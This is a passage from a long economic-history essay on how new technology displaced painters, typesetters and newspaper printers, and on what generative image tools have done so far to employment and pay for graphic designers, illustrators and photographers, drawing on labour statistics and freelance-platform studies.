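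The new occupation of desktop publisher was small, and it also shrank. The number of desktop publishers fell by 44 per cent between 2016 and 2020, and by another 44 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Desktop Publishers* projects a further fall of 14 per cent by 2035, to about 4,000, because graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly do the layout themselves and organisations publish more of their material electronically. Generative AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but the one before 2020 was just as large.

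The Bureau's earlier forecasts were much too optimistic. Its older guide, *Desktop Publishers*, projected a 15 per cent decline from 2010 to 2020, but employment fell by nearly three times that share in the last four years of the decade alone. The Bureau then projected a 12 per cent decline from 2020 to 2030, and the occupation lost more than three times that share in half the time. Counts this small are uncertain, and employers may have started listing some desktop publishers as graphic designers. Either way, the job of operating layout software did not last once people in related jobs could do it too.

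### Does the typesetter fit Bessen's estimates?

To support his claim that computer users take work from others in their industry, Bessen compares the growth of each occupation in each industry with the share of its workers who used a computer at work and with the industry's average computer use, weighted by pay.

In one version of the calculation, an occupation where everyone used a computer grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster than one where nobody did. But an occupation in an industry where everyone used computers grew 0.9 points a year more slowly than one in an industry where nobody did. The second estimate has a standard error of 0.47, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

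Bessen also checked whether fast-growing occupations were quicker to adopt computers. Occupations that used more computers in one decade grew faster in the next, but faster growth was not followed by greater computer use. This makes it less likely that growth caused the computer use, though something else could have caused both.

Typesetters are an extreme example of the pattern. Bessen's average effect of 0.9 points a year would leave an occupation without computers in a fully computerised industry about a quarter smaller after the study's 33 years than a similar occupation elsewhere. Specialist prepress shops lost almost two thirds of their workers in about twenty years, a far steeper decline.

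Bessen's method would also miss what happened to typesetters, because it counts the people who use computers and not the tasks that computers make easy for others. Many typesetters of the 1980s worked at computer keyboards all day, so a survey asking who used a computer at work would have put them among the occupations expected to grow. They lost work because designers and customers could now do the same job themselves.

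Bessen also dropped 24 occupations that did not appear in every census year. They held less than 3 per cent of workers, so dropping them hardly affects the averages, but they include the occupations that appeared or disappeared during the period, which matter most here. The sample leaves out the self-employed too, so it misses most of the growth that Webb found among designers.

### Where did the extra designers come from?

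Webb's figures show 56,000 graphic designers in design firms and freelance work in 1987, and 163,000 about twenty years later. The increase of 107,000 could have come from work that designers took from typesetters, printed matter that became worth making because layout was cheaper, work for advertising and the web, and general economic growth.

General growth is the easiest to estimate. American employment as a whole grew by about 30 per cent over the period. At that rate design would have added about 17,000 people, which leaves 90,000 to explain. But 86,000 of the extra designers were freelances, and the 1987 figure of about 4,000 freelances is hard to believe when design firms employed 52,000 people. Graphic design did not yet have its own industry code, and many of the workers called themselves illustrators. Employment at the firms alone grew from 52,000 to 73,000, or 40 per cent. General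 growth would account for about 16,000 of those 21,000 jobs, leaving 5,000 to explain.

So between 5,000 and 90,000 jobs of growth need a special explanation, depending almost entirely on how accurately the 1987 count covered freelancers. Neither figure includes designers working inside publishers, advertising agencies or other companies, where many of the new jobs may have been.

Work that passed directly from typesetters to designers cannot explain the top of that range. The specialist prepress shops lost 45,000 jobs, some of them held by platemakers and colour specialists. Customers took over part of the typesetters' work, and software automated another part. A designer making corrections on screen also needed less time than a designer and a typesetter sending proofs back and forth. The 45,000 figure leaves out typesetters at newspapers and general printing firms, but each lost typesetting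 job would have created far less than one new design job.

New printed matter is a more promising explanation for the years before the web. Book, magazine and miscellaneous publishers employed 176,000 people in 1987 and 300,000 about twenty years later, and commercial printing added well over 200,000 jobs by 1998. The material they produced had to be designed. Bessen's estimates across all occupations also support this explanation, since computer use was most strongly associated with employment growth in the 1980s, before the commercial web existed. But the 1990s were also a boom, and publishers would have grown somewhat even with the old typesetting methods.

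After the mid-1990s, the web is the likelier source of new design work. American internet publishing and broadcasting employed about 30,000 people in 1990 and nearly 198,000 in 2016, while newspaper publishing fell from 458,000 to 183,000, according to infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016). Advertising added another 40,000 jobs in Webb's comparison. These totals cover whole industries, and most of the people in them were not designers. Still, a company that wanted a website needed a designer, even if it had never paid a typesetter for brochures.

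The effects of cheap layout and the web are also hard to separate. Designers learned to work on screen by making printed pages, then used the same computers and many of the same skills to make websites. CreativePro argues that web pages would have been dull without the advances of desktop publishing. If so, some of the growth in web design was a delayed effect of cheaper printed pages.

Webb counts 230,000 jobs lost in printing over the ten years from 1998 and about 250,000 gained in design, publishing and advertising from 1987, and finds the match curious. It is a coincidence, because the two counts start at different dates, and commercial printing lost hardly any jobs over the full twenty years. Most likely, designers and customers took over the typesetters' work in roughly the first ten years, while cheaper layout and a good economy kept print growing, and the web then supplied much of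 the later demand for designers.

Designers' pay is another reason to doubt that taking over typesetters' work made designers scarce. Bessen's 2015 article found that the median designer's wage had stayed flat for thirty years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates as freelancers. Bessen argues that the best-paid designers earned more because they had taught themselves to design for the web and phones, while the typical designer still worked mainly in print.

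## Did displaced workers move into the new jobs?

Some displaced workers moved into the new jobs, but probably only a minority. A trade can gain thousands of members without taking in anyone from the trade it damaged, so we have to follow individuals from one job to the next rather than rely on total counts. For painters, the evidence is a few biographies and some arithmetic. For printers, researchers interviewed people who were still working when the machines changed.

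### Painters who became photographers

In 1931 the German critic Walter Benjamin wrote that by 1840 most miniature painters had already become professional photographers. That can't be right for Britain, where the first public portrait studio opened in March 1841. Its owner, Richard Beard, was a coal merchant. Antoine Claudet, who opened a rival London studio a few months later, sold glass. Both men had capital, which mattered because the £200 licence for Daguerre's process was nearly two thirds of what a miniature painter charging Finney's three guineas could gross in a year.

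Censuses recorded people's current trades but not their earlier ones, so they don't show how many photographers had been painters. Edinburgh's directories allow a rough estimate. Between 1840 and 1860 the number of portrait and miniature painters in the city fell from 38 to 29. If all nine missing painters had opened studios, they would have run a third of the city's 27 photographic businesses in 1860. Some of the nine surely died or retired instead, but newcomers may also have replaced painters who switched, which would make the estimate too low. For former painters to have been a majority of Edinburgh's photographers, at least 14 would have had to switch, more than a third of the city's portrait and miniature painters in 1840.

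Some painters switched to photography. Henry Collen, who painted miniatures for Queen Victoria, took a licence from Talbot in 1841, when he was in his forties. He made photographic portraits on paper, many of which he finished by hand, and gave up the business within a few years. The landscape painter David Octavius Hill joined the young photographer Robert Adamson in Edinburgh in 1843 because he needed likenesses of hundreds of people for a group portrait. Adamson ran the camera and Hill arranged the sitters. After Adamson died in 1848, Hill went back mainly to painting. Josiah Johnson Hawes of Boston had painted portraits and miniatures for about ten years before he took up the daguerreotype at 33, and he was still a photographer when he died in 1901.

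Hawes was the youngest of the three and the only one who changed occupation for good. Three careers are weak evidence that age mattered, especially since biographers choose people whose pictures survive. In other families, the next generation made the change. Charles Basebe was still painting miniatures in the 1860s, but his sons became photographers.

Women seem to have moved into photography least often. Jay found only one woman photographer in England in 1851, although women who painted miniatures had had ten years to switch by then. Some may have coloured photographs at home, but clerks often failed to record such work.

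### Colouring and retouching as a second career

In 1857 *Harper's Weekly* observed that the portrait painter's vocation was "not gone but modified", according to Fine Books Magazine. The magazine adds that most portrait painters ended up colouring photographs by hand, but gives no figures. The *Harper's* writer also thought the old methods of portrait painting were defunct. Edinburgh's directories listed 21 portrait painters in 1860 and 24 in 1870, so most of the city's portraitists evidently kept their old title, even if they supplemented their income with other work.

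Colouring photographs used a painter's skills. Colourists brushed powdered pigment onto daguerreotype plates without scratching them, and used watercolour on paper prints. Studios also sold large prints painted over so heavily in oils that customers could hang them as paintings. A miniaturist already knew how to mix flesh tones and work at a tiny scale, and no longer had to draw the face.

At Eastlake's £1 a day, a colourist in a leading London studio made nearly as much in a year as a miniaturist who sold 100 portraits at Finney's price. But the colourist worked for wages and the card carried the studio's name, while miniaturists signed their work and dealt with the sitters themselves.

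The carte de visite then made colouring harder to sell. At £1 for a ten-hour day, a colourist cost the studio two shillings an hour. If each card took half an hour, colour would have added a shilling to a picture that sold for 1s 4d, and the colourist had to repeat the work on every copy. A retoucher could instead work on the glass negative, softening wrinkles and hiding blemishes with a pencil. Half an hour of this added a shilling to the whole order, or a penny a card on a dozen. The half-hour is a guess, but the difference would hold for any length of time. Cheap copies therefore favoured retouching, which used less of a painter's skill, and left colourists mainly with large single portraits. A painter who took up colouring in 1850 may have had to change jobs again in the 1860s.

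### The New York printers' bargain

Printers are easier to follow than painters because most who worked at big-city newspapers belonged to one union, which in New York was Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) describes the local's control over the composing rooms as extraordinary. Foremen belonged to the union, seniority decided who did which job, and a printer with a steady position could hire his own substitute whenever he liked.

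The local used this control to delay new machines for about 25 years. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) reports that in the early 1950s, some 3,000 units for setting type from punched tape were running elsewhere in the United States, but none in the composing rooms of New York's daily papers. After a strike and lockout that stopped the papers for 114 days in 1962–63, and slowdowns in 1965, the local won a veto over automated equipment, which it kept until 1974.

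That spring the printers struck at the *Daily News*, but the paper still came out. Staff from outside their union ran the photographic typesetting machines, and members of other unions crossed the picket line. The printers settled after 16 days. Helen Zalph, a printer there, recalled in a 1981 interview that it had looked doubtful "whether we would get back at all" (History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*).

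The settlement let publishers automate as they pleased. In return, they guaranteed a job for life to every regular printer and substitute then employed, even if the union never signed another contract. Anyone who retired early could take a bonus of up to $15,000. The agreement covered 1,785 people, 810 of them at the *New York Times* (History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*). Union members accepted it by 1,009 votes to 41 (TIME's *New York Goes Modern*).

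Publishers had several reasons to pay so much to a union that had just lost a strike. The *Times* still needed its printers, since it kept using Linotypes until July 1978, four years later. The printers also gave up the right to strike and to support other unions' strikes. The guarantee would cost less every year, because the composing rooms had taken on no apprentices since the 1960s, so the printers were already fairly old, and publishers did not have to replace those who left. The union's long delay therefore probably made the settlement cheaper.

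### What the printers did next

The anthropologist Eve Hochwald interviewed 35 of these printers at the start of the 1980s. They ranged in age from 42 to 84, with an average of 62, and 18 of them could already have retired on a full pension (Hochwald 1988, *Cold Type*). They stayed partly because their wages were about double what the pension would have been. Hochwald adds that money was not the only reason, citing *Printers face automation* (1980), a study by the sociologists Theresa Rogers and Nathalie Friedman of the choice between staying and early retirement.

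Most of those who took the bonus were younger regular printers, who would receive the largest sums and had the most time to start again. Some used the money to try to open print shops. Hochwald's sample leaves out the printers who took the bonus, so it describes people for whom staying was the best choice.

The union insisted that everyone who stayed learn all the new equipment, in a course of about eight weeks. Printers had previously served apprenticeships of four to six years. Linotype operators now typed advertisements, the men who had locked metal type into pages pasted up paper columns, and some proofreaders tallied how much each department used the computer. Only the machinists, who now repaired computer terminals, had learned a skill that other kinds of employers would pay for.

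The printers' pay did not fall. The contract protected the old wage scale and added automatic cost-of-living increases, and Hochwald found printers, journalists and the papers' computer programmers all earning between $25,000 and $40,000. But the printers had less work to do. Zalph said in 1981 that her composing room had half as many printers as before and could handle almost double the work. Some men clocked in and went home, and colleagues clocked them out later.

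Almost none of these printers moved into the new occupations. They stayed with their employer under a job guarantee, and other people became the programmers and systems analysts. The director of the union's retraining scheme, a former Linotype operator, told Hochwald he wished the old apprenticeships had included more layout and design, because the printers could then have moved to the art department. That training would have been even more useful by the end of the decade, when designers with Macintoshes were taking over typesetting.

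An older case in New York suggests what would have happened to these men without the guarantee. In 1954 the American Safety Razor Company moved its Brooklyn factory to Virginia, and the workers, most of them over forty, lost a strike against the move. Six months after the factory closed, 74 per cent of those their union surveyed were still unemployed, Freeman reports. The company moved rather than automated, and the union had a reason to look for hardship, but the case still suggests that middle-aged factory workers in the city could struggle to find new jobs, even in a decade of strong growth.

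### Wapping, 1986

British newspaper compositors also had a powerful union and faced a publisher who could print without them. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its four national papers to a new plant at Wapping in east London. When more than 5,000 workers went on strike, the company dismissed them and ran the plant with help from members of the electricians' union. The strike ended in February 1987, and the strikers received compensation but not their jobs. Most of the strikers were clerical, warehouse and other staff rather than compositors, but the compositors lost the work their union had reserved for them.

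Murdoch had equipped the plant before the dispute began, so he did not need the old workforce to cooperate for four years, as the *New York Times* had. The law was different too. Cockburn's afterword to a later edition of *Brothers*, a study of English newspaper compositors first published in 1983, attributes their defeat to computers and the Thatcher government's anti-union laws. But the New York printers had no more help from other unions in 1974 than the British printers had in 1986. The New York printers probably did better because they settled while the publishers still had a use for them.

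### Who was left out

The New York guarantee covered people who already worked in newspaper composing rooms. Substitutes were the last group included, and they did well because many had waited years for a permanent job. The guarantee did nothing for people who might have become apprentices in 1975. Freeman finds the same pattern in other New York industries, where unions protected their members' jobs better than they preserved those jobs for the next generation.

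Printers in the city's small commercial shops belonged to the same local but had no guarantee, and there was too little work for all of them. About 1,200 took part in a scheme to share it. A printer worked for about nine months, long enough to qualify for unemployment benefit, then gave up the job to a colleague whose benefit had run out. The union topped up state benefit to about 80 per cent of normal income, and those in work paid for this with about 16 per cent of their wages. The scheme spread the loss fairly evenly among the printers who took part, while newspaper printers in the same city had no such loss.

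Few women could benefit. Hochwald found only three working as newspaper printers in New York in the early 1980s. One, whom Hochwald calls Trudy, had learned the Linotype at a vocational school because she could not get an apprenticeship. She applied for jobs by letter using her first initial, and employers hung up when a woman answered the telephone. She worked as a proofreader and only occasionally got a Linotype shift. Hochwald met no black or Hispanic printers. Colleagues said the few there had been were younger men, who had gone to minority-owned presses or taken the bonus.

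*Out of Sorts* (Brown, 2022) concludes that workers in non-union shops must have suffered the heaviest losses from the 1980s on. These shops set type photographically or by computer, and their workers were more often women and people of colour than the union's members were. Brown infers the losses from who worked where, and has no count of what became of these workers. Karen Brodine, a poet who set type on computers for low pay from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, was one of the very few who left an account of the work.

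Older printers could do badly even when their employer still had skilled work. The *Chicago Sun-Times* moved its older printers into door-to-door sales and hired people mostly in their twenties for the remaining skilled jobs, according to CWA's *Chicago Sun Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*. (CWA is the Communications Workers of America, which absorbed the typographers' union in 1986.) The ruling found that the company had probably hoped to push the older printers into accepting a buyout, as fifteen did. Detroit's newspapers had to be more generous to about 90 workers with lifetime job guarantees, offering each one $70,000 to retire early after a strike that ended in 1997, CWA reports.

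### Did typesetters become desktop publishers?

Bessen, who wrote desktop publishing software in the 1980s, says that many typesetters learned enough about computers to become desktop publishers, and calls it "a huge shift". The remark appears in BU Law's *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment*, without figures. Some typesetters certainly made the change, but a software maker mostly meets those who buy the software, and would have seen much less of those who closed their shops or took other work.

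The New York newspaper printers were too old to test whether Bessen is right. Their average age was 62 around 1981, so they would have averaged about 66 when PageMaker came out in 1985. If many typesetters became desktop publishers, they must have been younger people from the specialist firms and small shops, and nobody seems to have tracked their careers.

Workers in those shops already used computers and knew how a page should look, so they had a better start than Linotype operators. But their customers were learning to do the same work at their own desks, so there were fewer jobs to move into. Some typesetters left the field. Michael Neuschatz, a union typesetter from the early 1970s whom Brown interviewed, later earned a doctorate and became a researcher in science education. He had worked in shipyards, restaurants and a post office before he set type, so he may have found it easier than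 most to start again.

Bessen and colleagues have better data on a more recent period, covering about five million Dutch workers at nearly 36,500 companies between 2000 and 2016. Over five years, workers whose firms invested in automation lost an average of 11 per cent of one year's earnings, and state benefits replaced only 13 per cent of the loss. This average is modest, but it includes everyone at the firm, not just the people whose tasks were automated, so it is weak evidence of what happens when an occupation nearly disappears. Bessen's claim is therefore plausible for some typesetters, but there is no evidence that it holds for most.

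### Who could move

The table compares the painters with three groups of typesetters.

| Group | Skills they could still sell | Bargaining power | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature painters, 1840s–1860s | Colour and fine brushwork | None | Some coloured photographs or opened studios, others kept painting or gave up |
| Hand compositors, 1890s | Nearly everything except the layout of the type case | Strong in big cities | Many ran Linotypes for higher pay, and some older men left |
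| New York newspaper printers, from 1974 | Little beyond proofreading and paste-up | Strong until 1974 | Same employer and pay, with less to do |
| Typesetters in non-union shops, 1980s | Keyboard skills and knowledge of page layout | None | Mostly unrecorded |

Of the factors in the table, transferable skill made the most difference to whether people got the new jobs, and bargaining power to whether they kept their income if they didn't. The hand compositors of the 1890s had both. Their union could insist that members run the Linotypes, and employers soon found that members ran them best. The New York local was at least as strong in 1974, but the new keyboards were laid out like a typewriter's, so Linotype operators were no more useful on them than typists.

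Older workers were at a disadvantage in all the cases we can check except under the New York contract, where an older printer with a guaranteed wage did better than a young one looking for a trade. In 1900 the union's journal printed a letter found in the room of a printer who had lost his work to the Linotype. Its writer called himself "a victim of the monster", Brown reports. Union writers of the time openly accepted that the change would sacrifice some older men.

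Gender affected both who got the new jobs and what they paid. Women took many of the new keyboard jobs, which were often non-union and had low pay and few benefits. Cockburn found that English newspaper composing, once entirely male, also began to employ women as the technology changed. Hochwald argues that union men had helped to cause the low pay a century earlier, when they treated women printers as unskilled whatever their experience. Employers could later class typesetting as women's work and pay less for it. This may explain the low wages, but computers would have removed the need for a separate typesetter in any case.

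The speed of a trade's decline matters because a trade can shrink a good deal through retirement alone. If careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread and a trade stops recruiting, a fortieth of the original workforce retires each year, leaving half after 20 years and a quarter after 30. Edinburgh's miniature painters also fell to a quarter of their number in 30 years, from 12 in 1840 to 3 in 1870. With such small numbers the match is partly luck, but the trade could have shrunk that much without forcing out any painters, simply because no young people joined.

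American specialist prepress shops shrank faster than they would have through retirement alone. They had 70,000 workers in 1987, and retirement would have left about 35,000 by 2007. The actual number was 25,000, so at least 10,000 people must have left the shops before retirement age, and more if the shops hired anyone during those years, as they surely did.

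## What has generative AI done to image-making work so far?

American employers had 197,830 graphic designers on their payrolls in May 2025, 16,430 (7.7 per cent) fewer than a year earlier. This fall is the clearest sign in official statistics that people who make images have lost work since text-to-image models reached the public in 2022. The number of photographers on payrolls seems to have held steady, and counts of employees miss most illustrators, who work for themselves. National counts also don't show why the designers' jobs went. Freelance websites provide better evidence on causes, because economists could compare requests for images with requests for other work before and after the new models came out.

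### Graphic designers on the payroll

The 2025 count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a large annual survey of employers. The Bureau counted 212,720 graphic designers in May 2023. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles official data on nine occupations, gives the 2024 figure as 214,260. Adobe sells design software and AI image tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but these figures are the government's.

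Sampling error cannot explain the drop, since the standard error of the 2023 estimate was only about 1,500 jobs. The timing is harder to establish because each year's estimate pools six half-yearly rounds of the survey, covering three years. The 2025 estimate shares four rounds with the 2024 estimate and replaces those of November 2021 and May 2022 with those of November 2024 and May 2025.

If all six survey rounds counted equally, replacing two of them would lower the total by 7.7 per cent only if the new rounds showed about 23 per cent fewer designers than the old ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because the Bureau favours responses from similar survey rounds when it fills gaps. But the published "one-year" fall is partly a fall over three years, starting before image generators were generally available. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the end of the hiring boom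 that followed the pandemic.

The decline of print is another possible explanation for the loss of graphic design jobs. In 2023, printing firms and publishers of newspapers, magazines and books employed 27,520 graphic designers, 13 per cent of the total. Even if they had cut a fifth of those jobs, that would account for only a third of the loss.

Employers may also have retitled some graphic designers. The Bureau counts web and digital interface designers separately, so a designer who moves from brochures to phone apps leaves the graphic designer count. There were 113,330 interface designers in May 2025, with median pay of $104,000 compared with $62,960 for graphic designers. Retitling could explain the whole fall only if about one in seven interface designers were recently retitled graphic designers. That seems too many, but a few thousand is plausible.

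The third possibility is a weaker economy, which usually hurts marketing budgets early. It can't fully explain the decline either, because the number of American employees in all occupations did not fall by anything close to designers' 7.7 per cent. Customer service representatives, another group that AI could easily affect, lost 4.8 per cent of their jobs in the same year, according to Gizmodo, which notes that the Bureau had put both occupations on a 2024 list of 18 related to AI. That was a loss of 130,180 jobs, but a smaller share than designers lost.

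Employers could have made most of this reduction without dismissing anyone. Before the decline, the Bureau expected about 20,000 openings a year for graphic designers, or about 7 per cent of all graphic design jobs, including self-employment. Nearly all of these openings would come from people retiring or changing occupation. If companies had left almost every vacancy unfilled for a year, their design staff would have shrunk by roughly the amount the survey shows. That would mainly have hurt people looking for a first or second job in design.

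Pay is consistent with this, though it is weak evidence that demand was healthy. The median graphic designer's wage rose by 2.7 per cent in the year to May 2025, about as fast as prices. We might expect lower pay if AI had made designers much less valuable, but the median also rises when companies hire fewer beginners, because fewer low-paid people are counted.

### Illustrators, photographers and the self-employed

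The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, who make up much of the image-making workforce, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections include them. The table shows both counts. Every row comes from Adobe's compilation except the one on photographers, which comes from the Bureau's wage survey and its career guide, *Photographers*.

| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 | All jobs, 2024 | Median pay after inflation, 2015–25 | Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 |
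|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | 265,900 | −1.2% | +2.1% |
| Photographers | 51,760 | 151,200 | no figure | +2% |
| Art directors | 53,070 | 135,000 | −5.8% | +4.2% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 113,330 | 128,900 | +17.8% | +7.0% |
| Special effects artists and animators | 19,970 | 57,100 | +17.4% | +1.6% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | 26,500 | −12.1% | −1.2% |

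Fine artists had the worst record on pay, with their median wage falling from $60,560 in May 2024 to $55,490 a year later. Adobe warns against reading much into a single year for such a small occupation, but notes that their pay after inflation had been falling sharply since about 2021. That decline seems to have begun before image generators were widely available, and inflation was unusually high in those years.

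The category also combines painters and sculptors, who sell to collectors, with illustrators, who draw for books, magazines, greeting cards and wrapping paper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists* projects that jobs in the category will fall from 28,900 in 2025 to 28,000 in 2035, or 3 per cent. The bureau expects collectors and museums to support fine artists while AI illustrations compete with illustrators. Officials don't publish how many of the 28,900 are illustrators, but if half are, and jobs for painters and sculptors hold steady, illustrators would lose about 6 per cent of their jobs.

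The number of fine artists rose from 26,500 to 28,900 between the 2024 and 2025 counts, while pay for those on payrolls fell. More people may have been selling art, or illustrators who had lost staff jobs or regular clients may have started describing themselves as self-employed. A person who earns $10,000 a year from commissions still counts as having a job in illustration, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of how much work illustrators have.

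Photographers have fared better by these measures. Of the 151,200 in 2024, about 66 per cent were self-employed and roughly 51,400 were employees. The employer survey in May 2025 counted 51,760 employees, and their median wage had risen by 5 per cent that year, faster than prices. An image generator can't replace photographers who record weddings, school classes and news events, because they have to be present. It can replace some pictures of products and models, and most of what stock photographers sell.

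The Bureau expected the number of self-employed photographers to grow because more amateurs and hobbyists would start charging for their work. It also expected phone cameras and online picture libraries to hold demand down. Together, these forecasts imply more photographers with less work each. Two thirds of photographers could have lost income since 2022 without affecting the wage figures.

### What the official forecasts assume

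In *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total American employment will grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035, and art and design jobs by 1 per cent. The Bureau says generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in the arts, design and media because it can automate repetitive tasks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of slow growth assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace. The Bureau adjusts individual occupations for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change, and it warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than before. Arts and design was one of the groups where it made the most changes for AI, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, so the forecast does reflect some expected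 losses.

A good argument for this caution is that occupations consist of many tasks, and employers usually take years to reorganise work around a new tool. *Graphic Designers*, a page on the US government-sponsored site O*NET OnLine, lists 19 tasks for the job. An image generator can help with perhaps five of them, such as preparing rough sketches and producing new images. It doesn't meet clients to settle what they want or prepare files for a printer. The list also includes pasting up layouts, a job that mostly disappeared with the typesetters, so officials are slow to remove tasks as well.

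The argument applies less well to illustrators. A publisher who commissions a calendar picture is buying one finished image, and a generator can produce all of it. In Bessen's terms, the machine can do the entire job for that customer, so cheaper pictures create no extra work for the illustrator.

Employers have been more pessimistic than the Bureau. For its 2025 report on the future of jobs, the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,000 employers with over 14 million workers in 55 countries. They expected graphic design to be the 11th fastest-declining job over the next five years, according to Creative Boom's *It's official*. The previous edition had described it as moderately growing. App and website design was among the fastest-growing jobs in the same survey, according to Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* The college has an interest in promoting its courses,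 but the contrast fits the American pay figures. The survey measures employers' expectations, which may turn out to be wrong.

The Bureau projected 5,600 more graphic design jobs between 2024 and 2034, but in the first year, by May 2025, employers had cut nearly three times that number. One year can't refute a ten-year projection, especially when the projection includes the self-employed and the count does not. But the Bureau was also much too optimistic about desktop publishers in the 2010s.

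### Are young people bearing the losses?

If employers shrink their design teams by not replacing people who leave, beginners should suffer most. Studies of the whole labour market in 2026 give this some support. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that since late 2022 French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

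Both studies are consistent with a slowdown in hiring that does little harm to people who already have jobs. Edinburgh's miniature painting trade may have shrunk in the same way, through retirement. But neither result is specific to image-making, and young people's jobs in exposed occupations could have suffered for other reasons. For example, companies that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 would also have cut recruitment first.

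The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not behind the weak job market for young Americans. Unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates, who tend to work in occupations exposed to AI, and for young people without degrees, who mostly don't. AI is unlikely to explain a problem that affects both groups. The report also finds that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years.

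This is a good argument about the labour market as a whole, but it has little bearing on designers. Only about one American employee in 800 is a graphic designer. If they all lost their jobs, national unemployment would rise by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so steady growth in most graduates' occupations could easily hide a collapse in graphic design.

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs think AI is hurting employment in graphic design, marketing, customer service and parts of the technology industry, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). They count 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count may include layoffs with other causes, because companies choose which reason to give and some would rather cite AI than poor sales. It also leaves out vacancies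 that companies never filled and freelancers who stopped getting commissions, which are probably the two most common ways for image-makers to lose work.

Economists who compare "exposed" and "unexposed" occupations face a further problem with artists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five well-known measures. Three estimate whether AI could help with an occupation's tasks or abilities, and two use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The Bureau ranks every occupation on each measure, takes the median rank within each of these two sets, and sorts occupations into four groups from low to very high.

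Most of these measures cover language models but not image or video generation, and the three theoretical ones assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. Illustrators write little, so illustration could rank as less exposed than copywriting on such a measure, even though a client can now get either from a chatbot. A study that used one might put some of the people most affected by image generators in its comparison group. It would then understate the harm to illustrators and, slightly, the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

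### Freelance websites

Freelance websites record when a client asks for work, what kind of work it is and whom the client hires. Economists can use these records to see a change within weeks and to check whether requests for images fell more than requests for work that AI could not do.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large international site between July 2021 and July 2023. After image generators came out in 2022, posts for image-making work, such as graphic design and 3D modelling, fell by 17 per cent relative to posts for work that needs manual skills. This means there were 17 per cent fewer image-making posts than there would have been if they had followed the same trend as the manual posts, so the figure excludes the effect of any general slump on the site.

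The method assumes that the two kinds of work would have moved together without AI. This is doubtful because businesses rushed online during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 and needed logos and banners. If that demand was already fading by 2022, image posts would have fallen faster than others anyway. But the same economists also found a 21 per cent relative fall in posts for writing and coding in the eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A single fading boom is a less convincing explanation for both falls because they followed different release dates.

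Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed individual freelancers instead of job posts. After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in the most exposed kinds of writing work got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. Freelancers who sold image work had losses of a similar kind after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. A good record did not protect freelancers from these losses, and the most successful may even have lost more than the rest.

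These individual losses are much smaller than the falls in job posts. The studies cover different occupations and periods, and many posts never lead to a hire, so clients could stop posting casual requests without much effect on freelancers' income. The individual losses are the better guide to what happened to people who already had customers, while the falls in posts better indicate how many clients tried the tools.

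Together the two studies are the strongest evidence so far that AI has replaced paid image work. They show how requests and earnings changed just after specific releases, compared with other work over the same period. They don't show whether the clients who left were buying $20 logos or $2,000 illustrations, unless we assume the site's prices resemble those of the wider market. Most established illustrators find clients through agents, art directors and personal contacts, and may have kept more of their work.

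The evidence is also dated, because it covers the image generators of 2022 and early 2023, which often garbled lettering and drew hands with too many fingers. A client who wanted one detail changed usually had to generate a new picture. By 2025, the leading generators could produce legible text and edit existing pictures, so clients could use them for posters, packaging and revisions. A study of the same sites today would probably find a larger loss of simple jobs. It might also find new jobs, since some clients now pay people to correct or finish AI pictures.

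### What illustrators report

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the illustrators who replied, 26 per cent said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 37 per cent thought it had reduced the value of their income from illustration. It is hard to know how typical these respondents are.

Nearly 800 of the union's roughly 12,000 members answered the survey, and only some of them were illustrators. Members chose whether to take part, and those who had lost a commission had more reason to do so. If illustrators who had lost work were three times as likely to reply as other illustrators, their true share would be about 10 per cent instead of 26. If some illustrators had left both the trade and the union, the survey would have missed them, and the true share would be higher.

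Illustrators can also be mistaken about why they lost work. A client who stops calling rarely explains why, and may have run out of money or found a cheaper illustrator. The answers are more reliable when a client openly replaced a commission with an AI picture, or asked the illustrator to touch one up for a lower fee. But a union survey reaches established illustrators who work for publishers, whom the employer survey and the freelance sites both miss. Together, the union survey and the freelance studies make it very likely that at least a sizeable minority of illustrators had lost some paid work within two years of the first popular image generators.

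### Stock images and the growth of the market

Stock-image websites sell ready-made pictures to advertisers, publishers and web designers for a small fee or a subscription. These sites are the best place to look for market expansion because they record every sale, whether a person or AI made the picture. Buyers and human sellers can also fare differently on the same site.

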